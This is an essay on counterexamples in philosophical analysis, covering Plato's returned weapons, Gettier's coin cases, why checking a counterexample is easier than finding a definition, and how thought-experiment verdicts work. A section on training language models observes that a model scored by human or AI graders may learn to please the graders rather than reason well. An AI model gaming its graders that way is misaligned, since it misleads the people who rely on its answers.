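# Counterexamples as the Checkable Part of Conceptual Analysis

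## Definitions, counterexamples and the Gettier case

Conceptual analysis is the attempt to say what a concept such as knowledge, justice or lying amounts to. The result is usually a definition, a set of conditions that every instance of the concept meets and that nothing else meets. Other philosophers then test the definition by looking for a counterexample, a possible case that the definition classifies wrongly. The practice is at least as old as Plato. *The Counterexample Game* (Drucker and Mahowald, 2026) describes philosophy graduate students who play it as a game in which one player offers a definition, another attacks it, and the first tries to repair it.

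### What a definition claims

In a definition of this kind, each condition is meant to be necessary, so that nothing falls under the concept without meeting it, and the conditions together are meant to be sufficient, so that whatever meets all of them falls under the concept. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Necessary and Sufficient Conditions* (2003) gives the example that if Nellie is an elephant, she has a trunk, which makes a trunk necessary for being an elephant. This doesn't define an elephant, because other things may have trunks too. The entry also gives the traditional definition of a Cockney as someone born within the sound of Bow Bells, the bells of a London church, a condition that is both necessary and sufficient.

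In symbols, a definition of a concept C by conditions D has the form "C if and only if D", and it breaks into two conditionals:

- if C, then D (the conditions are necessary);
- if D, then C (the conditions are sufficient).

In standard logic, a conditional "if p, then q" is false only when p is true and q is false. So a definition can go wrong in exactly two ways. It is too broad if some case meets the conditions but does not fall under the concept. It is too narrow if some case falls under the concept but does not meet the conditions.

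Drucker and Mahowald use a rough definition of lying as an illustration: to lie is to say something you don't believe is true. This is too broad, because an actor who announces on stage that he has murdered the king says something he doesn't believe, but he isn't lying. A change made in response to a counterexample is a repair, and one possible repair here is to require that the speaker also deceive the listener. This excludes the actor, since nobody in the theatre believes him. But it also excludes a boy with chocolate on his face who says he never touched the cake and doesn't fool his mother. He is still lying, so the new definition is too narrow.

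Neither the actor nor the boy needs to exist, because a definition has to fit possible cases as well as actual ones. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Analysis of Knowledge* (2001) explains that a definition can get every actual case right and still fail, because a proper analysis should be a necessary truth. Suppose every animal with a heart also happens to have kidneys. Having kidneys would still not be what having a heart *is*, since an animal with a heart and no kidneys is possible. An invented case can therefore refute a definition, just as a real one can. Philosophers call such a case a thought experiment. Someone describes a situation and asks for a verdict, which is a judgment about whether the concept applies.

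Most philosophers agree that a good definition must at least give conditions that hold in every possible case where the concept applies and in no others. They disagree about what more it must do. Some want it to list the components of the thing itself, as a chemist lists what is in a sample, while others want it to lay out the structure of our concept. Counterexamples test only the agreed minimum, so they do not test whether the conditions explain anything. If we are certain to celebrate when John wins his race, then our celebrating is a necessary condition of his winning, in the logician's sense, but it does not explain why he won.

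### The returned weapon

The usual first example of the method is from Plato's *Republic*, written around 375 BC. Cephalus, a rich old man, tells Socrates that the chief use of money is to let a decent man die without having cheated anyone and without owing anything to gods or men. Socrates takes from this a definition of justice as telling the truth and paying back what one has received. He then describes a case in which a friend of sound mind lends you his weapons, later goes mad, and asks for them back.

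If you return the weapons, you pay back what you received, so by the definition you act justly. But you ought not to return them, and doing so would not be just, so the definition is too broad. It is arguably too narrow as well, since if you keep the weapons, you do the right thing without repaying what you owe.

Socrates offers no argument for the verdict. He presumes that everyone would admit it, and Cephalus's agreement settles the matter between them. Cephalus then leaves to attend a sacrifice, and his heir, Polemarchus, takes over the defence.

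Polemarchus appeals to the poet Simonides, who held that it is just to give each person what is due to him. Socrates returns to the madman, whose weapons are in a sense due to him but still should not be handed over. Polemarchus replies that what is due to friends is some good and what is due to enemies is some harm. Socrates points out that people misjudge one another. On this definition, a man who has taken bad people for friends and good people for enemies would act justly in helping the bad and injuring the good. Polemarchus then redefines a friend as someone who both seems good and is good. Counterexamples are only one of several ways to attack a definition, and Socrates answers this version with a general argument instead. He argues that harming people makes them less just, and that a just man cannot make others unjust by exercising his justice.

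Thrasymachus, who has been trying to interrupt for some time, then loses his temper. He tells Socrates to stop asking and start answering, since Socrates has noticed that "it is easier to ask questions than to answer them". He means this as an accusation, but it also fairly describes the exchange so far, in which Socrates has refuted every definition offered and proposed none that he is willing to defend.

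### Smith, Jones and the ten coins

The most famous modern counterexample concerns knowledge, and specifically knowledge that something is so, as opposed to knowing a person or knowing how to swim. The definition under attack is the justified-true-belief account. Someone knows a proposition, on this account, if and only if:

1. the proposition is true;
2. the person believes it;
3. the person is justified in believing it.

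The truth condition is there because nobody can know what is false. A pupil who is sure that eighty-four is a prime number does not know it. The belief condition requires outright belief, which is close to having settled the question, and not just a hunch. The justification condition excludes lucky guesses. In the Stanford Encyclopedia's example, William flips a coin and is convinced for no reason that it will land tails. When it does, his belief turns out to be true, but he did not know it would land that way. A person can be justified in a belief without ever having argued for it. Most people could not say how they would justify the belief that five plus five is ten, but they are justified because their evidence supports it.

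In *Is Justified True Belief Knowledge?*, Gettier (1963) argued in about three pages that these conditions are not sufficient. He assumed first that a person can be justified in believing something false. He also assumed that justification carries over through deduction, so if you are justified in believing P, deduce Q from P, and accept Q for that reason, you are justified in believing Q. He then told the following story.

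Smith and Jones have applied for the same job. The company president has assured Smith that Jones will get it, and ten minutes ago Smith counted ten coins in Jones's pocket. So Smith has strong evidence that Jones will get the job and has ten coins in his pocket. Smith sees that it follows that the man who will get the job has ten coins in his pocket, and he accepts that too. But the president was wrong, and Smith himself will get the job. Smith also has ten coins in his own pocket, though he doesn't know it.

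Smith believes that the man who will get the job has ten coins in his pocket. The belief is true, because Smith himself will get the job and has ten coins in his pocket. It is also justified, because Smith validly deduced it from the claim that Jones will get the job and has ten coins in his pocket, and the president's word and the count of Jones's coins gave him good evidence for that claim. The claim was false, but Gettier assumes at the outset that a person can be justified in believing a false claim and in believing what they validly deduce from it. All three conditions are met, so the account classifies Smith as knowing that the man who will get the job has ten coins in his pocket.

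Yet it seems clear that Smith does not know. Gettier's reason is that the proposition is true because of the number of coins in Smith's own pocket, which Smith has never counted. Smith based his belief on the coins in the pocket of the man he wrongly thought would get the job. The account is therefore too broad, which is all Gettier claims. The case gives no reason to think that truth, belief or justification is unnecessary for knowledge.

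His other case has the same structure. Smith has excellent evidence that Jones owns a Ford. He picks Barcelona at random and deduces that either Jones owns a Ford or his friend Brown is in Barcelona. Jones doesn't own a Ford and is driving a rented car, but Brown happens to be in Barcelona. Philosophers now use the name "Gettier case" for any case in which a justified belief is true by luck and seems not to be knowledge. Such cases are much older than the name. The Indian philosopher Dharmottara, writing around 770, imagined thirsty travellers who mistake a mirage for water and, on reaching the spot, find real water under a rock. Bertrand Russell described a man who reads the correct time off a stopped clock.

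Many philosophers quickly replied to Gettier, often by proposing a further condition to repair the account. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, nearly all epistemologists (philosophers who study knowledge) now agree that the account has counterexamples, though not everyone outside that group gives the expected verdict on every Gettier case. No replacement account has won wide acceptance.

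The account of knowledge that Gettier refuted was a fairly recent proposal. Baumgaertner and Molyneux (2025), in *The Paradox of Self-Consultation and A Theory of Epistemic Work*, repeat a common story in which it was orthodox from Plato's time until 1963. Dutant (2015), in *The Legend of the Justified True Belief Analysis*, accepts that Gettier refuted the account but denies that it was the traditional one, and the historical evidence favours Dutant. Verhaegh (2025), in *Justified True Belief*, examined nine English-language epistemology textbooks published between 1899 and 1959 and found that the earlier ones rarely tried to define knowledge. Many epistemologists of that period held that knowledge is not a kind of belief, so they would have had no reason to ask what must be added to belief. Gettier's refutation is a little less astonishing given how recent the account was, but the ten coins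 case is still a counterexample to it.

### Principles as targets

Counterexamples also work against principles, which are general claims that aren't meant as definitions, such as moral rules. Socrates' story about the weapons contains a case against the rule that one should always tell the truth, because he adds that it would not be just to speak nothing but the truth to a man in that condition either. If your friend, out of his mind, asks where you have put his sword, and telling him would be wrong, then the rule, taken strictly, is false.

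A principle such as "one should tell the truth" is a single conditional (if an act is a case of telling the truth, it is what one should do), so the only counterexample is a case of telling the truth that is not what one should do. The fact that one should do other things too doesn't refute the principle, but it would refute a definition of right action as truth-telling, because it would show that the definition is too narrow.

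Whether a counterexample refutes a principle also depends on whether the principle was meant to hold without exception. The case of the mad friend refutes "always tell the truth", but not the weaker claim that there is always some reason to tell the truth, since a defender can say that the reason was present but the danger outweighed it.

### The missing reward

This now matters in practice because developers would like language models, the programs behind chatbots, to reason well about philosophical questions, and it is hard to see how to train them to do so. Much of the training works by reward. The model produces several answers to a question, a scoring procedure gives each answer a number, and an algorithm adjusts the model's internal parameters to make answers like the high-scoring ones more probable. Over many rounds, the model gets better at producing whatever the procedure scores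 highly. In some fields a reliable check can compute the score, which is then called a verifiable reward. For example, a proof checker goes through a formal proof line by line and accepts or rejects it, and a unit test runs a piece of code and compares the output with the correct one. Philosophy has no such check for whether a definition of knowledge or justice is right. A developer can ask people, or another model, to grade philosophical answers, but then the model learns to produce what the graders like, which may not be good philosophy.

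Counterexamples might let a developer score attempts to define knowledge without knowing the right definition, so long as someone or something can tell that Smith does not know about the coins. Finding a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem took far more work than checking it, and Baumgaertner and Molyneux see a similar difference in philosophy, where it is very hard to produce a definition that survives and comparatively easy to recognise a genuine counterexample. But in Plato the check was Cephalus's agreement, and in Gettier's paper it was that the verdict seemed clear. Neither is much like a proof checker, so it remains open whether counterexamples can be used this way.

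## Why checking a counterexample takes less work than finding a definition

Baumgaertner and Molyneux imagine an epistemologist who reads Gettier's paper and sees at once that his cases work. Years later she publishes her own definition of knowledge, and within months somebody refutes it with a case she had not considered. She can tell immediately that the case is genuine. Her wrong definition suggests that she didn't know what knowledge requires, but then it is hard to see how she could tell that the case refuted it. Her critic raises a similar puzzle, because he regularly produces cases that other people's definitions misclassify. That seems to require knowing where the right boundary is, yet he can't write down the right definition either.

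This is related to an old puzzle in Plato's *Meno*, where Meno asks Socrates how he will recognise what he is looking for if he doesn't already know what it is. Baumgaertner and Molyneux add that there are three levels of difficulty. Defining a concept such as knowledge is the hardest. Refuting someone else's definition with a counterexample is moderately hard. Checking someone else's counterexample takes little longer than understanding it. All three tasks seem to draw on the same grasp of the concept, so one would expect them to be equally easy or equally impossible.

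### Why two kinds of knowledge are not enough

We can recognise many things that we can't describe. Most people can recognise a friend's face but couldn't draw it from memory. US Supreme Court Justice Potter Stewart could not define pornography but said he knew it when he saw it. Perhaps epistemologists can likewise recognise knowledge without being able to state the criteria.

Baumgaertner and Molyneux think this explanation has some merit but falls short in two ways. It names the ability without explaining how anyone can sort cases reliably without access to the criteria. It also divides our access to the concept into two kinds, although there are three grades of difficulty to explain. If the critic can recognise knowledge but can't state its criteria, we would expect him to be good at checking and bad at defining, but we have no reason to expect refuting to fall in between. The same goes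 for the distinctions between tacit and explicit knowledge, between conscious and unconscious information, and between knowing how to use a concept and knowing what it consists in.

The psychologist Daniel Kahneman divides thought into a fast system that makes many errors and a slow one that makes fewer. Adding a third system doesn't explain the difference between checking and defining, because people check counterexamples quickly and, it seems, accurately, but define concepts slowly and usually incorrectly. Positing three unrelated systems with the right mix of speed and accuracy would only restate the puzzle.

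A more promising but incomplete explanation is that the harder tasks take more steps, as multiplying 48 by 32 takes more steps than multiplying 2 by 2. There is always a slightly longer multiplication, so from this alone we would expect a continuous range of difficulty, and we couldn't tell which of the three tasks should be hardest.

### Searches inside searches

In their own answer, they keep the idea of steps and add that each harder task contains many runs of an easier one. They treat our grasp of a concept as a black box. Given a description of a case, it returns yes if the concept applies and no if it doesn't, though they allow that it may sometimes return nothing. We can't look inside to see what criteria it uses, so to find them we have to try cases, note the verdicts and guess at the rule behind them.

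Checking a case *c* against a definition *t* then means working out how *t* classifies *c*, consulting the box, and comparing the two. Call the work this takes w(c, t). To refute *t*, you have to check one case after another until you find a clash. If the clash comes on the nth case, the total is

w(1, t) + w(2, t) + … + w(n, t).

To find a definition that has no counterexamples, you have to search for counterexamples to one definition after another until one survives. If the *m*th definition survives, the total work is the sum of the work in all *m* searches. If a critic is lucky enough to find a counterexample on the first try, refuting a definition takes no more work than checking a counterexample. Otherwise refuting takes more work than checking, and finding a definition takes even more.

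Someone who wants to know whether all ravens are black is in the same position. If you give her the hypothesis and a white raven, she only has to look at the raven. If you give her the hypothesis alone, she has to search through ravens. If you give her neither, she has to search through hypotheses and, for each one, through ravens. This is why Baumgaertner and Molyneux say that conceptual analysis is more like an experiment philosophers run on themselves than like a proof. It also explains the puzzle about the epistemologist, who could consult the box on any case she thought of but hadn't thought of that one.

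The same structure shows up in logical notation. Let Falsify(x, y) mean that *x* is a genuine counterexample to *y*. Then the three tasks are to settle three different questions:

- checking: is Falsify(c, t) true?
- refuting: is there an x such that Falsify(x, t)? In symbols, ∃x Falsify(x, t).
- defining: is there a y such that no x has Falsify(x, y)? In symbols, ∃y¬∃x Falsify(x, y), which is equivalent to ∃y∀x¬Falsify(x, y).

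*Can Language Models Falsify?* (2025) tests whether language models can find an input that falsifies a given claim.

The question about defining has one quantifier inside another, with ∀ ("for every") inside ∃ ("there is"). Baumgaertner and Molyneux use this to argue that the three grades are real tiers. Checking takes one inspection. Refuting takes one inspection at best, but at worst it takes an inspection of every possible case, because the only counterexample may come last. Defining requires inspecting every case even at best, because even if the first definition you try is correct, you still have to confirm that nothing refutes it. So the luckiest search for a definition is no shorter than the unluckiest search for a counterexample, provided that nobody inspects the same case twice. Better judgment about which cases to try first can shorten a search a great deal, but on this argument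 it can't move a task into a lower tier.

In philosophy there is no end to the possible cases, so no one can check them all. Formal learning theory is the mathematical study of how observations can lead an inquirer to correct conclusions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Formal Learning Theory* (2002) calls a hypothesis refutable if, whenever it is false, some finite number of observations will eventually rule it out, and verifiable if, whenever it is true, some finite number will eventually establish it. "All observed ravens are black" is refutable but not verifiable, and "some observed raven is not black" is the reverse. Similarly, "this definition has a counterexample" is verifiable, while "this definition has none" is only refutable. Karl Popper built his account of science around this asymmetry.

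The search for a definition can still succeed. Suppose a philosopher lists all the candidate definitions in some order and always holds the first one that no case has yet refuted. If the list includes a correct definition, and she eventually finds a counterexample to every wrong one before it, she will reach the correct one and never leave it. But she will never be able to know that she has reached it. The encyclopedia entry quotes William James, who wrote that "no bell tolls" when inquiry has reached the truth.

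### A search with twenty questions

Suppose that twenty yes/no questions cover everything relevant about an utterance, such as whether the speaker believed it and whether he was on a stage. A case is then a set of twenty answers, so there are 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 possible cases. Suppose also that the correct definition of lying requires three particular answers, such as yes to questions 1, 2 and 3. There are 1,140 ways to pick three questions and eight ways to answer them, which makes 9,120 candidate definitions, only one of which is correct.

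Checking a case takes one consultation of the box. The number of checks needed to refute a wrong definition depends on how often its result differs from that of the correct one, which requires yes to questions 1, 2 and 3. If the wrong definition requires yes to questions 1, 2 and 4, the results differ only when the answers to 1 and 2 are both yes and the answers to 3 and 4 differ, which happens in one case out of eight. If it requires no to question 1, the two definitions never apply to the same case, and their results differ in one case out of four. The rates for all other wrong candidates lie in this range, so refuting one with randomly drawn cases takes four to eight checks on average. Refuting all 9,119 wrong candidates, with fresh cases for each, takes about 42,000 checks. Confirming the correct definition by going through every case takes 1,048,576 checks.

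Refuting is barely harder than checking here, because definitions with only three conditions are crude and a wrong one fails often. Definitions that join more answers apply to fewer cases, and a wrong one then disagrees with the correct one less often:

| Answers joined | Candidate definitions | Average random checks to refute a wrong one | Average random checks to refute every wrong one in turn |
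|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 9,120 | 4 to 8 | about 42,000 |
| 10 | 189,190,144 | 512 to 1,024 | about 97 billion |
| 20 | 1,048,576 | 524,288 | about 550 billion |

In every row, checking a case that someone else has found still takes one consultation.

The last column overstates how hard defining is, because it assumes that you learn nothing about one definition from testing another. In the three-answer version, you could draw random cases until the box returns yes, which takes eight tries on average, and then change the twenty answers in that case one at a time, checking the box after each change. The verdict flips for exactly the three answers that matter, so you find the correct definition in about 28 checks. Philosophers do something similar when they vary one detail of a story to see whether the verdict changes.

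Angluin (1988), in *Queries and Concept Learning*, worked out how large such savings can be in general. One of her strategies keeps a list of all the definitions that fit the verdicts so far and classifies each case the way most of them do. Any counterexample to the majority's classification eliminates at least half of the list, so 9,120 candidates need at most 13 counterexamples. Someone still has to find those counterexamples, and the majority's classification may not match any single definition on the list. Angluin also proved that some families of definitions allow no such savings. If each candidate applies to exactly one case, as in the bottom row of the table, then any method needs 1,048,575 questions in the worst case, even if it can use several kinds of question.

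Finding a definition doesn't always require checking every case. It does if you can infer nothing about the other cases from a verdict on one, but if you know in advance what form the correct definition takes, a few well-chosen cases may be enough. Philosophers usually don't have a fixed list of features to ask about, and much of the work of repairing a definition is thinking of a feature nobody had considered. Baumgaertner and Molyneux's ordering therefore seems right for philosophy, but the size of the gaps depends on how much we already know about the concept, which their argument doesn't establish.

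### What the account takes for granted

Baumgaertner and Molyneux assume that people can quickly recognise a genuine counterexample, and ask why, given this ability, the other two tasks are harder. They leave it to cognitive science to explain how the ability works. The brain might follow a rule without storing it, as a planet follows the laws of physics, or it might store explicit rules that introspection can't reach. Because they assume the ability, their account gives no independent reason to believe that checking is easy or that the verdicts are correct.

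Correct verdicts matter a good deal, and they matter more as definitions improve. Suppose the box gives a wrong verdict on one case in a hundred, at random. When definitions join three answers, most of the clashes you find will be genuine, because a wrong definition fails on at least one case in eight. When they join ten, a wrong definition fails on at most one case in 512, so there will be roughly five to ten false alarms for every genuine counterexample. Even the correct definition will appear to fail after about a hundred checks. Consulting the box again will expose most of the errors if they are random, but it won't help if the box makes the same mistake every time.

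When a definition clashes with the box, Baumgaertner and Molyneux conclude only that it doesn't match the criteria people intuitively use. That is enough if we want to describe our concept of knowledge. But if we want to find out what justice really requires, someone could accept that a definition clashes with our intuitive criteria and reply that the criteria are mistaken.

### Is good philosophy easier to recognise than to produce?

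People who hope to train AI systems in philosophy often rely on the broader claim that good philosophy in general is easier to recognise than to produce. In *Can AI do philosophy?*, a 2026 guest essay for the research organisation Forethought, Bentham's Bulldog gives the example of the influential moral philosopher Derek Parfit, whose work is much easier to recognise as very good philosophy than to match.

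The essay proposes an "escalating ladder" that relies on this difference. Human philosophers would grade AI systems on their philosophical skill, and developers would use the grades to improve them. If people can recognise work somewhat better than their own, this should produce systems somewhat better than most human philosophers. Those systems would then grade the next generation, and so on. Graders would assess the reasoning and try not to reward agreement with their own conclusions, though they would still treat a sufficiently absurd conclusion as evidence that the reasoning had gone wrong. Developers could also train several lines of systems separately and put more trust in the conclusions they agree on.

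Bentham's Bulldog does not claim that this will certainly work. At some level of skill, recognising good philosophy might stop being easier than doing it. An ideal Kantian and an ideal utilitarian might also reason equally well, in which case grading for skill would never decide between them. Bentham's Bulldog gives odds of perhaps 60% that the world could in principle build AI systems that discover the right answers to important moral questions.

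Wei Dai, who describes himself as self-taught in both AI and philosophy, had taken a gloomier view by January 2024 in *AI doing philosophy = AI generating hands?*. Image generators at the time were known for drawing hands with six fingers or two thumbs. Dai thought developers would probably fix this, because anyone can see that a hand is wrong, hand anatomy is well understood, and it is easy to take more photographs. Philosophy starts with the same problems, such as a shortage of good examples in the training data and a lot of poor material under the same label. But nobody can quickly produce more good philosophy to train on, nobody has an explicit account of what makes it good, and it is hard to tell how well a system is doing. Dai later noted that AI-drawn hands had improved a lot, as one would expect if quick feedback matters as much as he supposed.

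One reader replied to Dai that people would notice if AI systems were bad at philosophy and would not give them power, just as nobody would employ an AI mathematician that was bad at mathematics. This assumes the failures would be visible. Another reader suggested that AI-drawn landscapes might be just as faulty as AI-drawn hands, but that people are less sensitive to what is wrong with a landscape. If philosophical essays are more like landscapes, a grader would unknowingly pass many faulty ones.

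Philosophers will soon try to recognise good AI philosophy in the *AI philosophy competition*, which Zachary Goodsell and Elliott Thornley organise with money from Forethought. It offers $11,000 in prizes for essays produced with AI. Entries close on 31 October 2026, and a committee that includes David Chalmers and Hilary Greaves will judge them. But seeing that an essay is skilful is different from seeing that its conclusion is true, and many philosophers who admire Parfit think he was wrong about a great deal.

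Baumgaertner and Molyneux's account supports the ladder less than it may seem to, because they take only the verdict on a single described case to be easy. Recognising that a *definition* is correct means recognising that no case refutes it, which on their account requires the full search. A grader can see that Smith doesn't know about the coins much as someone can count six fingers on a hand, so Dai's objection is weak there, although experts do sometimes disagree about whether a proposed counterexample works. A grader has no comparable check for whether a new theory of knowledge is right. The case for easy recognition is therefore fairly good for counterexamples and much weaker for the definitions and theories that a developer would ultimately like a model to produce.

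## The steps in verifying a counterexample

To judge the story of Smith and the ten coins correctly, a reader has to get several things right and could get any of them wrong, even though most readers see at once that Smith doesn't know and don't feel they are following a procedure. Williamson (2023), in *Heuristics*, warns that there are "fool's counterexamples" just as there is fool's gold, and that first impressions can mislead us about both. Philosophy has no equivalent of the lab test that identifies real gold, so the judge (the person or model that decides whether a proposed counterexample is valid) can only think carefully about the case.

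The core of the check is short. In an essay in The Philosophers' Magazine that uses Dharmottara's trick case, we imagine the case, the theory predicts that it will be knowledge, and independently of the theory it clearly isn't, so the theory is false. A judge who wants to catch mistakes has to spell out a little more:

1. Fix the wording of the definition.
2. Confirm that the case is possible and that the description gives enough detail.
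3. Work out how the definition classifies the case.
4. Decide, without using the definition, whether the concept applies.
5. Confirm that the key words mean the same thing in the definition and in the verdict.

If the definition and the verdict disagree and the words have kept their meaning, the case is a counterexample.

### How each step can go wrong

One definition of lying is saying something you don't believe is true. A quiz contestant who has no idea what the capital of Australia is and guesses Canberra isn't lying. If "don't believe is true" means only that he lacks the belief, the definition wrongly counts his guess as a lie, so it is too broad. If it means that he believes the answer is false, the definition classifies him correctly. Nobody can tell whether the guess is a counterexample until the definition's defender picks a reading. If she changes the reading later, she has repaired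 the definition.

A story can also sound coherent but be impossible. Hesperus and Phosphorus are old names for the evening star and the morning star, which are both the planet Venus. Suppose someone claims that to visit Hesperus is to visit Phosphorus, and a critic describes an astronaut who lands on Hesperus but never goes near Phosphorus. A reader who knew no astronomy would find nothing wrong with the story, but it couldn't happen. Ichikawa and Jarvis (2007) use these names in *Thought-experiment intuitions and truth in fiction* to explain why they aren't worried that Gettier cases are impossible in this way. They argue that such hidden impossibilities depend on special features of names and of words for natural kinds, or on claims about what a thing must be made of or where it must come from. A possible case may still be unrealistic, and philosophers disagree about how much weight far-fetched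 cases deserve.

Other stories are possible but give too little detail to judge. In *Judgments about Thought Experiments*, Geddes gives a deliberately poor one, in which Smith believes that Jones owns a Ford and infers that someone in his office owns a Ford. We can't say whether Smith knows this, because we don't know what evidence he has or whether anyone in the office owns a Ford.

Sometimes a critic judges a case correctly but misapplies the definition. For example, a woman who happens to read the correct time off a clock she knows is broken doesn't know the time. This is not a counterexample to the justified-true-belief account, which also implies that she doesn't know, because her belief isn't justified. Such mistakes become easier to make as philosophers repair a definition by adding conditions.

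The judge has to reach the verdict without taking it from the description of the case or from the definition being tested. Malmgren (2011), in *Rationalism and the Content of Intuitive Judgements*, observes that a standard description of a case does not state whether Smith knows. If a critic writes that Smith "was right without knowing it", a reader who agrees is only repeating the story. A defender makes the opposite mistake if he reasons that Smith knows because he has a justified true belief, since this uses the definition to test itself.

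Finally, a football fan whose team has just lost may insist that he "knew" they would win. He means that he felt certain, but the definition concerns a different sense of "know". His remark therefore doesn't show that someone can know something false.

### The ten coins, step by step

If "justified" meant having evidence that guarantees the truth, Smith in Gettier's case would not be justified in believing that Jones will get the job, and the case would not refute the definition. Gettier rules this reading out by assuming at the start that a person can be justified in believing something false. The case is clearly possible, since anyone could stage it with two applicants, a misinformed president and twenty coins. Malmgren adds that our verdict on a staged case would have at least as much weight as our verdict on an imaginary one. Smith meets all three conditions, so the definition classifies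 him as knowing, but the independent verdict is that he doesn't know.

Confirming that the words keep their meaning is harder. Smith believes that the man who will get the job has ten coins in his pocket, and he has Jones in mind. If his belief is about Jones in particular, it is true and Smith knows it, because he counted Jones's coins, so the definition and the verdict agree. Gettier means the belief to be about whoever gets the job, and on that reading they disagree. A judge who switches between the readings could get either answer, but one who keeps to Gettier's will find that the case works. Gettier's other case, about Jones's Ford and Brown in Barcelona, doesn't have this ambiguity.

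### What the story leaves open

Gettier's text doesn't rule out that the company always slips ten coins into the pocket of the person it has chosen, and that Smith knows about this custom. If so, Smith does know that the man who will get the job has ten coins in his pocket, and the case is no longer a counterexample.

Ichikawa and Jarvis show the problem with a story about Joe, who sees a clock that reads 10:15 and concludes that he has fifteen minutes until Mr Pumbleton expects him at 10:30. The clock is slow and it is already 10:30, but a secretary has told Mr Pumbleton that the appointment is at 10:45. So Joe's belief that he has fifteen minutes is justified and true, but it isn't knowledge. They then add details that the text allows. If dozens of other clocks on the same wall show different times and Joe ignores them, his belief isn't justified. If instead Joe knows that Mr Pumbleton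 is watching him on closed-circuit television and will correctly predict that he needs fifteen minutes to reach the office, Joe does know that he has fifteen minutes.

Malmgren uses the term "deviant realisation" for a way a described situation could come about that fits every sentence of the description but that the description's author clearly didn't intend. Deviant realisations also occur outside epistemology. Many people judge it wrong to push a man in front of a runaway trolley even if this would reduce the number of deaths. The usual description doesn't rule out that pushing him would also cause a riot in which fifty people die.

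Deviant realisations don't save the justified-true-belief account, because it is refuted if there is even one way of filling in the story on which Smith has a justified true belief and doesn't know. Readers also keep their verdict when they hear of the company's custom, because they can tell that Gettier didn't intend it as part of the story. But then it is unclear what they were judging. They can't have meant that anyone who fits the description, in any possible situation, has a justified true belief without knowledge, because that is false.

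Ichikawa and Jarvis allow that a careful author might write a story with no gaps, but they point out that most of the texts philosophers use have gaps and work perfectly well. An author could also close the gaps by adding that nothing else in the situation gives Smith knowledge or undermines his justification. That won't help much either because, as Malmgren notes about a similar proposal, nobody would then need a thought experiment to see that Smith doesn't know.

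### Three accounts of the verdict

Three proposals differ on what the reader judges. Let G mean that a person stands to a proposition as the text describes, J that the person has a justified true belief in it, and K that the person knows it. The symbol □ means "necessarily", ◇ means "possibly", and A □→ B means "if A were so, B would be so". All three proposals are meant to lead to the same conclusion, ◇∃x∃p(J ∧ ¬K), or that someone could have a justified true belief without knowledge. The first two need the further premise that the situation described is possible.

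Williamson proposed in *Armchair philosophy, metaphysical modality and counterfactual thinking* (2005), and again in his book *The Philosophy of Philosophy* (2007), that the verdict is a counterfactual, a claim about what would be so if something else were. If someone were in Smith's position as the text describes it, that person would have a justified true belief without knowledge:

∃x∃p G □→ ∀x∀p(G → (J ∧ ¬K))

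We make counterfactual judgments all the time, as when a bad cook judges that the supper would have been inedible if he had made it. Williamson concludes that thought experiments don't require any special faculty of philosophical insight. His proposal also deals with the company that hands out coins. We assess a counterfactual by considering only the situations most like the actual one, and companies don't usually hand out coins.

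But sometimes the deviant situation is the actual one. Malmgren imagines discovering that her own uncle Smith fits a Gettier story exactly, but also has good reason to think he hallucinates people driving Fords. His belief isn't justified, so Williamson's counterfactual is false. It seems absurd that a fact about somebody's uncle could undermine the thought experiment. Ichikawa and Jarvis point out that students who reject the justified-true-belief account because of such a story would have deduced a true conclusion from a justified but false belief, so they would be in a Gettier case about the definition of knowledge. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy adds that we can't be sure there is no such person, so we would be less justified in our verdicts than we usually think.

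Williamson accepts that the discovery would falsify the original judgment, and suggests that philosophers resist this because they don't like admitting mistakes. Malmgren replies that this explanation is ad hoc, since Williamson trusts the same reaction when people dismiss deviant cases that are merely possible. Malmgren has the stronger argument, because the case of uncle Smith departs from the intended story in the same way as the merely possible cases.

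Ichikawa and Jarvis distinguish the text of a case from the story it tells. Readers of fiction take many things to be true in a story that no sentence states, such as that a professor in it has two eyes. In the same way, they take it that Joe has no second source of evidence. As Williamson (2009) summarises the idea, the story implies far more than the text does, including that there is justified true belief without knowledge. If s is the claim that things are as they are in the story, the verdict is a necessary truth:

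□(s → ∃x∃p(J ∧ ¬K))

Malmgren objects that we don't read thought experiments as we read fiction. It is false in *Hamlet* that Ophelia can move cups with her mind, but the Gettier story leaves open whether Smith can. The details we may add also depend on the theory we are testing. When we test a definition of knowledge, we may suppose that killing Smith would cause a riot, but we may not give him a second source of evidence. When we test a moral rule about killing, we may add the evidence but not the riot. No general convention of fiction explains this difference, and none rules out backup evidence. Dohrn (2016), in *Fiction and Thought Experiment*, adds that fiction is not guaranteed to be logically coherent. Ichikawa and Jarvis had already answered a similar worry of Williamson's by arguing that an expected detail usually isn't true in a story if it clashes with the rest of it.

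On Malmgren's own account, the verdict is only that someone could fit the description and have a justified true belief without knowledge:

◇∃x∃p(G ∧ J ∧ ¬K)

On Malmgren's account, the verdict is that someone could fit the description and have a justified true belief without knowledge. This directly contradicts the justified-true-belief account, and deviant realisations such as uncle Smith and the generous company can't falsify it. But it is too easy to satisfy. Geddes considers someone who wrongly judges that Smith has neither a justified true belief nor knowledge. On Malmgren's account, this person judges that someone could fit the description and have neither, which is true, as the deviant realisations show. So a mistaken verdict comes out correct, and two people who give opposite verdicts don't contradict each other. Geddes returns to Williamson's counterfactual but restricts it to what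 would *normally* hold in such a situation.

Malmgren is right that a single possible case is enough to refute the definition. But if a judge accepted any description that *could* be filled in to make a counterexample, Geddes's thin story about Smith and the Ford would pass, since one way of filling it in is Gettier's. The critic would have left the judge to find the counterexample. So the judge should ask whether the description, read normally, is enough to settle the verdict. If a deviant reading would change the verdict, the critic can add a sentence to exclude it, for example by saying that Smith has no other evidence about the coins.

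### Intuition or argument

Gettier thought it clear that Smith doesn't know, and gave as a reason that Smith never counted the coins that make his belief true. Philosophers disagree about whether the verdict is supported by how clear it seems or by the reason. Some hold that we rely on an intuition, a mental state in which it strikes us that Smith doesn't know. Geddes lists Goldman and Nagel among them, and Herman Cappelen and Max Deutsch among the sceptics. Cappelen, in *Philosophy Without Intuitions* (2012), denies that philosophers rely on intuitions as evidence, and Deutsch, in *The Myth of the Intuitive* (2015), holds that they support their verdicts with arguments.

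If intuitions are the evidence, a judge should record a verdict, and its value depends on how reliable the judge is. The judge should assess the reasons if arguments are the evidence, because an unexplained "no" is then worth little.

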